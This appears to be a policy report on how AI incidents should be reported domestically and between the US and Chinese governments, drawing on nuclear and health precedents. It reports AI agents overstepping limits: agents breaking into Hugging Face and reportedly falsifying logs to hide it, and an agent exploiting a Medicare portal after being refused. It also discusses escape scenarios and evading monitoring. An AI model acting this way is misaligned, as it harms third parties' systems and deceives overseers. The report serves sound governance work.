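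The remaining three led to no action. In an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, nobody had confirmed that the suspect used AI. Confirmed AI help in making the poison would trigger immediate escalation. In Canada, OpenAI's systems had flagged a user's violent conversations, and the company allegedly did not alert the police before that user carried out a school shooting. The assessors discarded this case because the AI system might have helped detect the attack but had not caused it. They also discarded the Israeli military's reported use of AI to select targets in Gaza, although they considered it the most severe case of the ten.

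That last result doesn't fit the criteria, because the assessors dropped the case under a military exclusion and the paper proposes no excluded fields. Gomez and Machado's summary for a general audience, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, also describes the scope step as a filter for matters such as military use. The US and China would have to agree explicitly on whether to exclude military incidents, since an autonomous military vehicle is one of the most common examples of what their channel might be for.

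The deepfake case shows how much the decision to report depends on judgement. One passage of the April study says that the severity step flagged the case once the assessors considered the images together. The appendix rates the combined harm at level 3, below the threshold, and attributes the escalation to the spread across at least twelve countries. The discussion puts the combined harm at level 4 or 5. If one team with ample time can rate the same incident three ways, officers in two capitals will probably disagree when they have to decide quickly.

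The authors concluded that the criteria worked reliably for sudden, severe incidents with a clear AI role. The evidence for this is limited because they wrote the criteria, chose the cases and judged the results themselves, without an independent list of incidents that should have been escalated. The two Russian cases also overlap. The authors acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. Because they picked well-known incidents, the exercise does not show how many false alarms the criteria would produce among the thousands of minor events in an ordinary year.

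### Three ways to miss an incident

In their comparison with existing law, Gomez and colleagues found three features of current rules that are likely to leave serious incidents unreported.

Many rules require a report only after harm is confirmed. Under SB 53, the theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A developer can see that someone has copied the weights, but it will probably never see what the thief does with them abroad. The people who might notice the resulting injuries would have no reason to connect them with a stolen model. Gomez and colleagues would therefore drop the harm requirement when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single organisation can see both the cause and the effect. The immediate triggers in step 3 are based on this argument.

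Rules also tend to judge incidents one at a time. A single deepfake would not justify a call between governments, and a legal definition built around single events does not cover a million of them. EU financial regulation addresses this by requiring banks to check every month for related computer failures and to treat them as one major incident if, taken together over six months, they cross the threshold. This is harder to copy for AI because different companies hold the relevant facts. In the Russian influence campaign, no developer's systems showed any sign of the pattern, and intelligence agencies and journalists had to piece it together. The time limits in step 4 are also a problem, because if a linked incident surfaces after the window has closed, the criteria provide no way to count it with the earlier ones.

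The last problem is legal language that nobody can measure. The EU's AI Act treats any "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights" as serious. To apply this during an emergency, an officer would need a list of the obligations, a view on what infringes each one, and a sign of infringement that is visible in a company's data. Gomez and colleagues recommend agreeing on measurable substitutes beforehand and testing them in exercises based on real incidents. Bessent's "national security event" has the same problem, and it may be worse because the two governments have no shared body of law to interpret it.

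A shorter version of the study adds a fourth problem, which is ongoing harm. If chatbots cause some psychological harm every week, an officer could escalate every week or never. It suggests setting a normal level of harm and reporting only marked increases, as financial regulators do with fraud.

### Narrower proposals for Washington and Beijing

Elmgren and Koh start from what two rivals might accept. Their definition covers danger to life or property, so states don't have to wait for confirmed harm. The incident must also call for a response that is "urgent" and "large-scale". Those two terms mostly determine which incidents qualify, and neither has a numerical threshold.

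They also propose a three-tier framework to govern when officials use the channel and how it works in each case. Their post explains the purpose of the tiers but not the conditions that separate them. The tiers may well follow a pattern similar to the distinction they drew from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. The NIST workshop slides refer only to a "qualifying" event, so they also don't specify which incidents to report.

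Elmgren and Koh's scheme is much narrower than the April study's. It excludes hostile acts that one side attributes to a state, and Chinese-linked or Russian state actors carried out three of the study's five escalated incidents. The other two, the deepfakes and the psychological harm, built up over many small events and would hardly count as discrete emergencies. Probably none of the five would pass through Elmgren and Koh's channel. This doesn't make either scheme wrong, because Gomez and colleagues want a common reference point for many countries and all kinds of harm. But the US and China would have to narrow Gomez and colleagues' criteria a great deal before using them. They would first have to exclude state-backed cyberattacks, even though the criteria worked best on a case of that kind.

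*Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* usefully sets numerical thresholds for reporting. Governments would report within 48 hours any AI incident that kills or seriously harms more than one person, costs more than $200,000, or seriously breaches or disrupts critical infrastructure for over an hour. Reports would be voluntary and confidential and carry no penalty. Each would summarise what failed, whether it was contained, what it affected and what would happen next.

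An officer could apply most of this without a lawyer, but the financial threshold is too low. Losses of $200,000 are ordinary in corporate computing, and the outline has no test of cross-border reach, so many local failures that no foreign government needs to know about would qualify. All three conditions also describe harm that has already occurred, so a developing catastrophe might not qualify.

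A shared vocabulary would help any of these proposals, and Godek and Elmgren make it the first task of the standing dialogue they propose. For a standard notification form, Elmgren and Koh point to the OECD's reporting framework, the public AI Incident Database and the harm classification scheme from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. These are useful for naming incidents and harms, but not yet for making quick decisions. Gomez and colleagues cite a review of the database which found that only 214 of more than 750 incidents had been labelled under the CSET scheme.

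### What health and nuclear safety use

Governments already apply triggers of this kind in other fields. Under Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations, which took effect in 2007, each country's designated office asks four questions about a health event:

- Is its impact serious?
- Is it unusual?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

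A country that answers yes to two of the questions must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of the assessment. Countries must always report smallpox, wild poliovirus, new subtypes of human influenza and SARS, without going through the questions. Officials do not need to confirm the cause before reporting.

The test suits uncertain situations because a country can answer yes to two questions before it knows how serious the event will become. Applied to AI without changes, however, it would make notification nearly automatic. Almost anything that runs on the internet can cross a border, and most serious failures of such a new technology are unusual, so the officer would answer yes twice before learning much about the incident. An AI version would need narrower questions, such as whether harm is spreading by a route that the developer cannot close, or whether a safeguard that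 other developers also rely on has failed. The list of diseases is easier to adapt, and step 3 of the April study is an attempt at an AI counterpart.

In nuclear safety, a state's legal duty to notify other states of an accident doesn't depend on the accident's severity rating. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which states adopted five months after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, requires a report when radiological consequences could cross a national boundary, however mild the accident is at home. The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, introduced in 1990 to inform the public, rates events from level 1 ("anomaly") to level 7 ("major accident").

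This separation is probably the most valuable idea for AI, where severity may stay unknown for weeks. A government could report an incident on the first day and rate it later. The border test transfers badly to AI, for the same reason as the health question about spread, so it would need to be combined with a minimum level of danger. An AI scale would also need to describe each level so that two assessors interpret it the same way. In one comparison, severity ratings by people and by a language model differed in 20 per cent of cases, a rate that Gomez and colleagues consider unacceptable for operational decisions.

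For the weeks of uncertainty, Gomez and colleagues propose a provisional rating based on the worst case. They use a quantity *D*, the share of the situation before the incident that nobody can restore, where 0 means full recovery and 1 means none. An assessor estimates it for four layers in turn: stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring its technical state and repairing the effects on society. If nobody can regain control, *D* is 1 for everything that follows. The total damage would be

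*I* = (*C* × *N* × *D*) + *C*ᵣ

where *C* here is the cost per affected person or organisation, *N* the number affected and *C*ᵣ the cost of reaching a new working state. Early on, officials will know almost none of these values. The first decision therefore rests only on the highest *D* that the evidence allows, and later findings can bring it down.

States that start by assuming the worst case are less likely to dismiss a disaster too soon, but they raise more false alarms. A first message could give a range of possible severity and a date for the next estimate, so that a later downgrade doesn't look like a change of story.

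### Three incidents under five schemes

The table shows how differently the schemes would treat the same three incidents. The first is the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The other two are invented. In the second, criminals copy the weights of a model with strong hacking abilities, but nobody has used the copy yet. In the third, an agent finds a way out of its closed test environment, but a monitor stops it before it reaches any outside system. The health and nuclear rules do not cover AI, so the table applies their logic by analogy.

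| Scheme | Hugging Face break-in | Stolen weights | Escape stopped during a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gomez and colleagues | Escalate while the developer cannot confirm control; possibly only an alert once the agents have stopped | Escalate at once | Alert if the escape could have done severe harm and other systems share the flaw; otherwise no action |
| Elmgren and Koh's definition | Debatable, since the need for a large-scale response is unclear | Notify, unless one side attributes the theft to a state | No notification |
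| 48-hour outline | Depends on the cost of the damage and on whether the platform counts as critical infrastructure | Unclear: no injury or disruption, and the owner still has the original | No report |
| Annex 2 questions | Notify: unusual and able to spread | Notify: unusual and able to spread | Unusual, but a second yes only if the same flaw threatens systems abroad |
| Nuclear rules | Notify, since effects could cross a border; rate later | Notify; rate later | No notification; at most a low rating |

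Four of the five schemes would lead to a warning about the stolen weights, though Elmgren and Koh's makes an exception for theft by a state. The fifth, which has the most exact numbers, is unclear on this case because the copied file has not yet hurt anyone and the owner's loss is hard to price.

For the break-in, the answer depends on who applies the test and when. Only OpenAI could have said whether the agents were under control, and it did not know until 20 July that they had caused the intrusion. By then Hugging Face had stopped the activity, so the strongest ground for escalation under the April criteria probably no longer applied by the time anyone could have invoked it. The 48 hours had also run out. But Hugging Face could have answered the health-style questions on 16 July without knowing whose agents they were. A trigger for AI incidents should therefore include some questions that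 a victim can answer before anyone has identified the developer.

The near miss produces the least communication, although it is the only one of the three incidents in which other developers could still fix the flaw before anybody exploits it. Under the April criteria, it can lead to an alert only if someone judges that the escape would have caused severe harm. At first, only the developer has the facts to make that judgement, and Gomez and colleagues point out that the developer also has the strongest commercial reason to decide that the event was immaterial.

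## How a government learns of an incident from a developer

Someone has to tell a government about an AI incident before it can warn another government. The victim may notice the damage, but usually only the developer can say that one of its models caused the damage. What officials find out therefore depends on what developers must report and what they choose to report when no law applies.

### Rules written for AI

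The EU has separate reporting rules for "high-risk" AI systems and for the most capable general-purpose models. *Article 73* of the EU's AI Act, scheduled to apply from August 2026, covers high-risk systems, which are those in sensitive uses such as medical devices or hiring. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, which quotes the Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice, sets specific deadlines for these reports. Signing the code gives a company a recognised way to comply with the Act. OpenAI has signed, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an entry on Kris Yotam's wiki.

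In the United States, the rules come from two state laws. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 (CalMatters, 2025), and New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. The two laws define a reportable incident in the same words, but New York's deadline is much shorter, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes as a marked departure.

| | Covered event | Clock starts | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality | Sharing with a foreign government |
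|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system on the EU market | Awareness of the incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or disrupted critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority, which notifies the Commission | Article 78 of the Act | Allowed under a confidentiality arrangement |
| EU code of practice | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Awareness that the model was involved | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Article 78 of the Act | Allowed under a confidentiality arrangement |
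| SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" | Discovery of the incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; in 24-hour cases, a suitable authority such as the police | Exempt from public records law | Not mentioned |
| RAISE Act | "Critical safety incident" | Determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | An office in the Department of Financial Services; in 24-hour cases, a suitable authority such as the police | Exempt from public records law, even after the office passes the report on | Not mentioned; "other governmental entities" may receive reports |

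Only the EU has clearly provided for sharing information with foreign governments. Article 78 lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with foreign regulators with which they have a confidentiality arrangement. California's list of permitted recipients, which Counsel Stack reproduces, consists of the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. The phrase "other governmental entities" in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) might include a foreign ministry, but the surrounding text is about coordination between agencies and the state's attorney general. In practice, a report from either state would reach the Chinese government only through the US federal government. Neither state has to forward reports to the federal government, so it could remain unaware of an incident that a developer had reported to the state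 on time.

The contents of the reports differ too. Signatories of the EU code must give the dates, the victims, the chain of events, the model involved and their own response, as far as they know them. They must then update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The initial report would contain most of what a foreign government needs. The two American states ask for the date, a "short and plain statement" of the incident, why it qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. An official could hardly work out from such a report which systems abroad were at risk.

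The state laws also let members of the public report incidents, so a victim such as Hugging Face could report one itself. They require large developers to send in summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. SB 53 protects employees who warn the state's attorney general or a federal authority of a serious danger.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

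The definition of a reportable incident is a bigger obstacle than the reporting deadline. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require harm that has already happened. Two require death or bodily injury after a breach of a model's weights or a loss of control. The third requires harm from a "catastrophic risk", for which the law sets a much higher threshold of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage.

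The remaining part of the definition covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It applies even if nobody was hurt, but excludes such behaviour in a test designed to elicit it.

The Hugging Face break-in might narrowly qualify as a reportable incident. The agents escaped from a closed environment and, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA, tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs. But they were taking a test of their hacking skills at the time, so a company's lawyers could argue that the exclusion applies. The case for reporting would be weaker still if an agent broke into someone else's server without deceiving its developer.

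California sued OpenAI over the break-in on 16 November. The claims described in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) concern unfair or fraudulent business practices and a public nuisance, not a failure to report. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI has asked for a stricter SB 53 that would require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and expose its confidential information. That requirement alone would close a gap, but it wouldn't oblige anyone to tell the third party.

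### Federal law and China

No federal law or rule specifically requires AI developers to report safety incidents, as Lee and Hedlin pointed out in October 2026. The accord that the White House reached with AI companies in September is voluntary. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act requires some reporting of cyberattacks, but Congress wrote it for the operators who suffer an attack.

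In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) proposed a voluntary federal hub for AI incident reports, probably at NIST, that would cost $10 million to $25 million a year. They expected companies to use it because reports would be confidential and NIST has no enforcement powers. Such a hub is a reasonable way to collect lessons from many small failures, as aviation has done for decades. It is less suited to urgent warnings because the company still decides when to report.

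China's general rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, set far shorter deadlines than any of the AI rules. Operators of critical infrastructure must report a serious incident within one hour, and most other network operators within four. But these rules mainly cover harm to the operator's own network. If an American agent broke into a hospital in Shanghai and the hospital noticed, it would have to report within hours, but it is much less clear that a Chinese developer whose agent broke into a hospital in Boston would have to tell anyone. Elmgren and Koh note that China's 2025 emergency plan puts AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, but they still consider domestic reporting underdeveloped in both China and the United States.

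### The Medicare breach

Australia's experience in 2026 shows how information can reach a foreign government when no duty to report clearly applies. On 18 June an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, was researching public spending on medicines. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. When the portal refused it some information, the agent chose to "scale the fence", as the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, put it (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*).

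The agent had found that the server would run commands sent through the portal's public interface without a login. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

Nobody in Australia noticed the Medicare breach. OpenAI found it only because it reviewed billions of past training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face affair. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

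At 2.42 am on 10 September, Australian time, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, describing a "security vulnerability". The email went to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public, and staff found it almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox. On 15 September they confirmed the flaw, told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, at 5.26 pm, and took the affected portal offline at 6 pm. The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September.

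Meanwhile, ministerial staff had read that OpenAI was disclosing other incidents, and worried that it would disclose this one before the government was ready. The agency's head of information security said he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach about two weeks after the email.

At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company's response "was not good enough", The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected, but had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light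 without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome.

### Detection and telling

By the dates usually given, 84 days passed between the breach and the email, though the true figure is closer to 83 because the breach fell on 19 June in Australia. OpenAI took up to 55 days to detect the breach and at least 29 more to tell the Australian government.

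Reporting deadlines affect only the 29 days. The table applies each deadline to the Medicare case, counting from 12 August, the latest date OpenAI could have learned of the breach.

| Deadline | Report due by | Days gained | Would the rule have applied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours (California, New York) | 13 August | 28 | No; nobody was in physical danger |
| 2 days (EU, critical infrastructure) | 14 August | 27 | No; the agent did not disrupt the service |
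| 72 hours (New York) | 15 August | 26 | No; the law was not yet in force, and the breach does not appear to fit its definition |
| 5 days (EU code, serious cybersecurity breach) | 17 August | 24 | Doubtful; Australia rated the impact as low, and the model was unreleased |
| 15 days (California) | 27 August | 14 | No; the breach does not appear to fit the definition |

Two to four weeks would have mattered, because OpenAI knew of an open security hole in a government server for at least 34 days before Services Australia took the portal offline, and anyone else who found the hole in that time could have used it. But even if a reporting rule had applied, the report would have gone to officials in Sacramento, New York or Brussels. The Australian government would have benefited only if one of those officials had passed the news on, which is what an incident channel is supposed to do.

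Lawmakers anticipated Kwon's reason for waiting, and all four sets of AI rules let a developer report first and add details later. New York's reporting deadline is the hardest to delay, because the countdown starts once the company has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, even if it is still investigating. The penalty is modest, though. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets a maximum of $1 million for a large developer's first failure to report and $3 million for each later one. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on its review of past incidents, so the maximum for a first offence equals about two days of that spending.

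China's one-hour and four-hour limits would not have shortened the 55 days, since a network operator can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed. Only OpenAI had the records, and it searched them because of a scandal over another incident. Of the measures discussed here, only the monitoring that OpenAI proposes for SB 53 could have made a large difference. In the Hugging Face case, a monitoring tool helped OpenAI find its agents' part in the break-in a week after it ended, and OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the same day. The contact was probably quicker partly because Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so OpenAI had little to gain from silence.

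### Whether domestic reporting must come first

Paul Triolo would put domestic reporting duties first, while Elmgren and Koh would start on the channel now rather than wait for them.

The Medicare breach involved unauthorised access by an autonomous agent, which supports Triolo's expectation that such access is a likely trigger for a notification. Yet the breach appears to fall outside both American state laws, and no federal law covers it. If Washington promised to warn Beijing of every such event, it would have no legal means of making companies report them. A threshold for notifying another government can't work if it is lower than the threshold at which companies must report at home.

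Other evidence supports Elmgren and Koh. OpenAI told Australia, though late and clumsily, when no Australian law on AI incidents required it to. It reportedly briefed the Trump administration before announcing its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already has agreements with the main American developers to test models before release, so officials and companies know whom to call. Some information would therefore reach a channel without any new law. Waiting for a law could also take a long time. More than two years after Croxton and colleagues proposed a voluntary hub, there is still no federal duty to report.

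A channel needs a narrow reporting rule rather than a mature reporting system, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. The rule would require developers to tell one federal office within about 72 hours of reasonably believing that one of their models has gained unauthorised access to an outside system. The office would also need permission to pass the facts to a foreign government. New York has already written several of the parts, including the deadline, confidentiality that continues after a report is passed on, and three named contacts at each large developer to answer enquiries from government bodies. Under both state laws, compliance with an equivalent federal rule can replace compliance with the state's own, so companies need not follow two separate procedures.

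China would need its own version, covering developers as well as the operators of damaged networks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the talks can most realistically aim for a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do domestically to reduce them. Matching domestic reporting rules would be a good subject for that conversation, because each government could adopt its own rule without waiting for a treaty. Meanwhile, negotiators could settle the contacts and message formats.

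## How a warning travels between governments

A government that knows about an AI incident still has to get the facts to someone abroad who can use them. Even a friendly warning can be delayed, as when OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal sat in an inbox for public tips for almost 36 hours. A rival government may also doubt that a message is genuine, mistranslate it, or leave it with an office that does nothing. Governments have worked on these problems since 1963, and three of the communication lines they set up are useful models for an AI channel.

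### The Moscow–Washington hotline

The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow connected teleprinters rather than telephones. Its cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963), each government had to keep its end running continuously and deliver any message promptly to its leader. Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English, so each gave the other equipment that could print its alphabet. When governments write in their own languages, they can send messages quickly and avoid arguments over who mistranslated what, but the receiver must translate correctly under pressure.

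The two sides exchanged encryption-key tapes through their embassies, so a forger would have needed a tape as well as access to the cable. This kind of authentication matters even more for AI incidents, because the sender's own network may be compromised and almost anyone can now fake a voice.

The 1963 hotline memorandum does not define an emergency. In 1962 the United States had argued that it was neither necessary nor desirable to list in advance every situation in which the line might be used, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, which reproduces a State Department account. Leaving the term undefined works for leaders, who can judge for themselves what counts as an emergency. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the United States used the line to prevent misunderstandings about its fleet in the Mediterranean. But few AI incidents will deserve a president's attention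 while a warning can still limit the damage, and a president could do little with technical details such as a list of compromised servers.

### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers are a closer model because officials, not leaders, run them. In 1983 a working group led by Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner called for centres that would watch around the clock for events that could lead to nuclear incidents. It also wanted them to keep the two governments in contact during nuclear terrorism and to host talks on nuclear doctrine. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) recounts that the governments settled for much less. The Centers would transmit the notifications that other agreements required, such as warnings of missile launches.

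The system grew from this narrow start. The State Department's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987) allowed the two sides to change the list of notifications as they reached new agreements. The Centers opened on 1 April 1988 and had exchanged 1,800 messages by the end of that year, according to the State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012). By 2012 the American Center was handling messages under 13 agreements with more than 55 governments.

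The State Department's *NRRC Watch Center* describes how the American end works. Staff cover three eight-hour shifts, and an officer qualified in Russian must always be on duty. An American agency with something to report sends the Center a draft. A watch officer checks the draft against the agreed format and the treaty, other staff review it, and the Center transmits it in English within the time allowed. When a message arrives from abroad, the officer translates it and distributes it to the agencies concerned. If it is urgent, the officer phones military and intelligence agencies before sending the written version.

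Fixed formats save a lot of time. Each type of notification has its own layout and standard wording, so the drafter only fills in the facts, and a computer can sometimes translate the result. The 1987 agreement also gave the operators a second text link, on which they coordinate each transmission and keep a printed record. An AI channel could use such a link for acknowledgements. These should confirm only that a message has arrived and is readable, because a duty officer who had to agree with the contents would need to consult superiors first.

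Staff test the line to Moscow every two hours, and a person has to answer. That comes to about 4,400 tests a year, roughly twice the number of messages the two countries exchanged in 2022 under New START, their treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. The table totals the American Center's traffic with all its partners from 2017 to 2022, using figures its director gave Gottemoeller and Zhukov.

| Subject of the messages | Messages sent and received, 2017–2022 |
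|---|---|
| Long-range nuclear weapons (New START) | 12,892 |
| Military activities in Europe (Vienna Document) | 9,342 |
| Conventional forces in Europe | 6,154 |
| Observation flights (Open Skies) | 3,230 |
| Chemical weapons | 864 |
| Missile and space launches (Hague Code of Conduct) | 581 |
| Nuclear tests and explosions | 96 |
| Service and miscellaneous | 76 |
| Cyber incidents | 26 |
| Intermediate-range missiles | 20 |
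| Total | 33,281 |

These totals show that the Centers are busy and reliable, but not that they prevented a war, as Gottemoeller and Zhukov concede. An AI channel would carry far fewer messages, since most of the Centers' messages report planned or routine events and a channel for serious accidents might carry a handful of warnings a year. Its staff would get their practice from tests and non-emergency exchanges. In 2024, Christian Ruhl proposed that the United States and China notify each other of major training runs and new AI-enabled military systems. This would add routine messages, but notices of training runs would reveal a good deal about each country's progress to a competitor, so the proposal is a poor place to start.

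Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe the Centers' notifications as "in essence preauthorized". A treaty already specifies what the sender must report, so a senior official doesn't have to approve each message. An AI channel badly needs this kind of preauthorization and would have trouble copying it, because sending a notification would usually mean admitting a failure.

The Centers' best-known message did need senior approval. On 11 September 2001, American forces went on high alert while the Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down. The State Department's Center told Moscow that the alert was "not directed at Russia". No treaty required this message, and Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage had to order it. A duty officer with news of a runaway AI agent might not reach someone as senior and as willing, so the two governments would have to agree beforehand on a short message that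 the officer may send without approval.

### The Defense Telephone Link

In February 2008, after years of talks, American defence officials announced the Defense Telephone Link between the American and Chinese militaries (Patterson, *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries*). Defense Secretary Robert Gates used the first call, that April, to congratulate his Chinese counterpart on a promotion (Department of Defense, *Gates Tests Phone Connection with China*, 2008).

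A call normally requires 48 hours' notice, which Elmgren and Koh object to. During a crisis, however, either side may request a call without notice under the Department of Defense's *Military Crisis Notification Mechanism for Use of the Defense Telephone Link* (2015).

Even under the exception, the other side has 24 hours to reply in writing and may refuse. The two sides must also agree on who will speak, although either may propose a substitute if the first choice is unavailable. They prefer to complete the call within 48 hours of the request, so a crisis call could take two days without either side departing from the procedure. Elmgren and Koh are therefore right that the link is too slow for many AI incidents, even if the notice rule is not the main reason.

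A telephone call is also the wrong medium for much of what an AI warning would contain. The request form asks for the callers' names and titles, the reason for the call and the proposed times, but the callers exchange the facts themselves by voice. A voice call is fine for one general to reassure another, but it would be a bad way to pass on the credentials and server name that connected OpenAI's agents with the Hugging Face break-in. An AI channel should at least copy the two militaries' annual review of every call that either side proposed.

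### Cyber incidents and the Centers

In June 2013 the United States and Russia announced three links for cyber incidents. Arms Control Law's *Call Me, Maybe* (2013) lists them:

- The two countries' computer emergency teams would exchange technical information about malware and other threats.
- The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers would carry notifications and "formal inquiries about cybersecurity incidents of national concern".
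- A secure line would connect the White House and the Kremlin in a crisis.

Technical staff, duty officers and senior officials thus each had their own channel. According to the American Foreign Policy Council, the senior line connected the American cybersecurity coordinator with his counterpart in Moscow, so even a crisis call did not have to start with the presidents. Using the Centers also meant that the two governments did not have to build and staff a new office.

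The provision for inquiries is the most useful precedent for AI. Each government could "quickly and reliably make inquiries of one another's competent authorities", according to a White House statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *The fear of a (cyber) Cold War acknowledged by a new hotline*. A victim in Hugging Face's position would need such a route, but Elmgren and Koh's design focuses on the state that knows it has had an incident.

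Governments have used the arrangement very little. The 26 cyber messages in the table cover both the American-Russian measures and a separate scheme in the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe (OSCE), a body of more than 50 states. They make up fewer than one in a thousand of the Center's messages over six years, although the two governments had many cyber incidents to discuss in that time. The weapons treaties specify what each side must report, while the cyber measures leave far more to each government's judgement. This probably explains a large part of the gap between weapons and cyber messages, and it suggests that an AI channel without a duty to notify might also see little use.

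States first used the OSCE scheme in 2020, to report on the SolarWinds cyberattack, which Washington later blamed on Russian intelligence. Gottemoeller and Zhukov say that the American Center shares data on who was behind cyberattacks with OSCE partners. Elmgren and Koh would keep attribution off their AI channel. The SolarWinds case suggests that this rule would be hard to maintain once a government has both a channel and a grievance. The Center still worked on cyber incidents in December 2024, according to Gamberini (2024), in *INSS visits National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center*.

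The United Nations offers all its members something simpler. Since 2024 it has kept a global directory in which states can voluntarily list a diplomatic and a technical contact for cyber incidents, and UN staff check periodically that the contacts respond. The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* is stricter. It requires states to promptly report any change in their contacts to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which keeps the list up to date. Officials can use a directory to find whom to contact, which would have saved OpenAI and Australia a day and a half, but it doesn't provide a common form or make anyone reply.

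### The IAPS design

Elmgren and Koh drew on nuclear, cyber and public health precedents for seven principles. They want a channel that is:

- bilateral, because the United States and China lead in advanced AI and two parties are easier to coordinate than many;
- narrow in scope and in regular use;
- voluntary and limited to communication, so that neither side gains an advantage;
- focused on risks that both countries share;
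- formally recognised, with provisions for renewal and lasting funding;
- housed in civilian agencies;
- open to a wider scope or more participants later.

Most of this closely follows the history of the Centers, which also began with two countries and a short list of subjects and expanded only after the procedures worked. The difference is that warnings here would be voluntary, while nearly all the Centers' traffic comes from notifications that governments had already promised to send. That is a weakness, though an acceptable one in a first version. A compromise would keep warnings voluntary but require a government that receives a message or an inquiry to at least acknowledge it within an hour. Acknowledging a message takes the receiver almost no effort and reveals no secrets.

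It also matters who drafts the message format. AI Safety in China, a newsletter, summarises the views of a Chinese expert who favours mutual reporting of safety incidents but says China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that Washington alone defines. A form drafted entirely by the State Department would invite this objection. Joint drafting would take longer, but it would also require the two sides to agree on how to translate terms such as "loss of control" before an officer has to translate them during an incident.

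Elmgren and Koh suggest that a foreign ministry and a technical agency host the line together on each side. The State Department would lead for the United States, since it already runs the American Center and has a new Bureau of Emerging Threats. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, would supply the expertise and the contacts with developers. In China, the Foreign Ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration, the main AI regulator, which oversees security assessments of models before release. Elmgren and Koh also consider putting the Cyberspace Administration in charge, to connect the line more directly to technical experts.

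The choice of department within the Foreign Ministry could matter as much as the choice of ministry. The department for North America led the 2024 Geneva talks, according to Geopolitechs, while the head of the arms control department co-chaired China's AI dialogue with Britain. Arms control officials are probably the better choice, because they are more used to giving routine answers to notifications sent on a form.

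Unclear authority is a problem for the proposal. Asia Society finds that no American institution clearly controls model evaluation, release decisions or talks with other governments about AI risk, and that China has its own version of this problem. Bessent and He, who head the dialogue, could supervise the channel while the hosts that Elmgren and Koh suggest run it day to day.

### Civilian or military hosts

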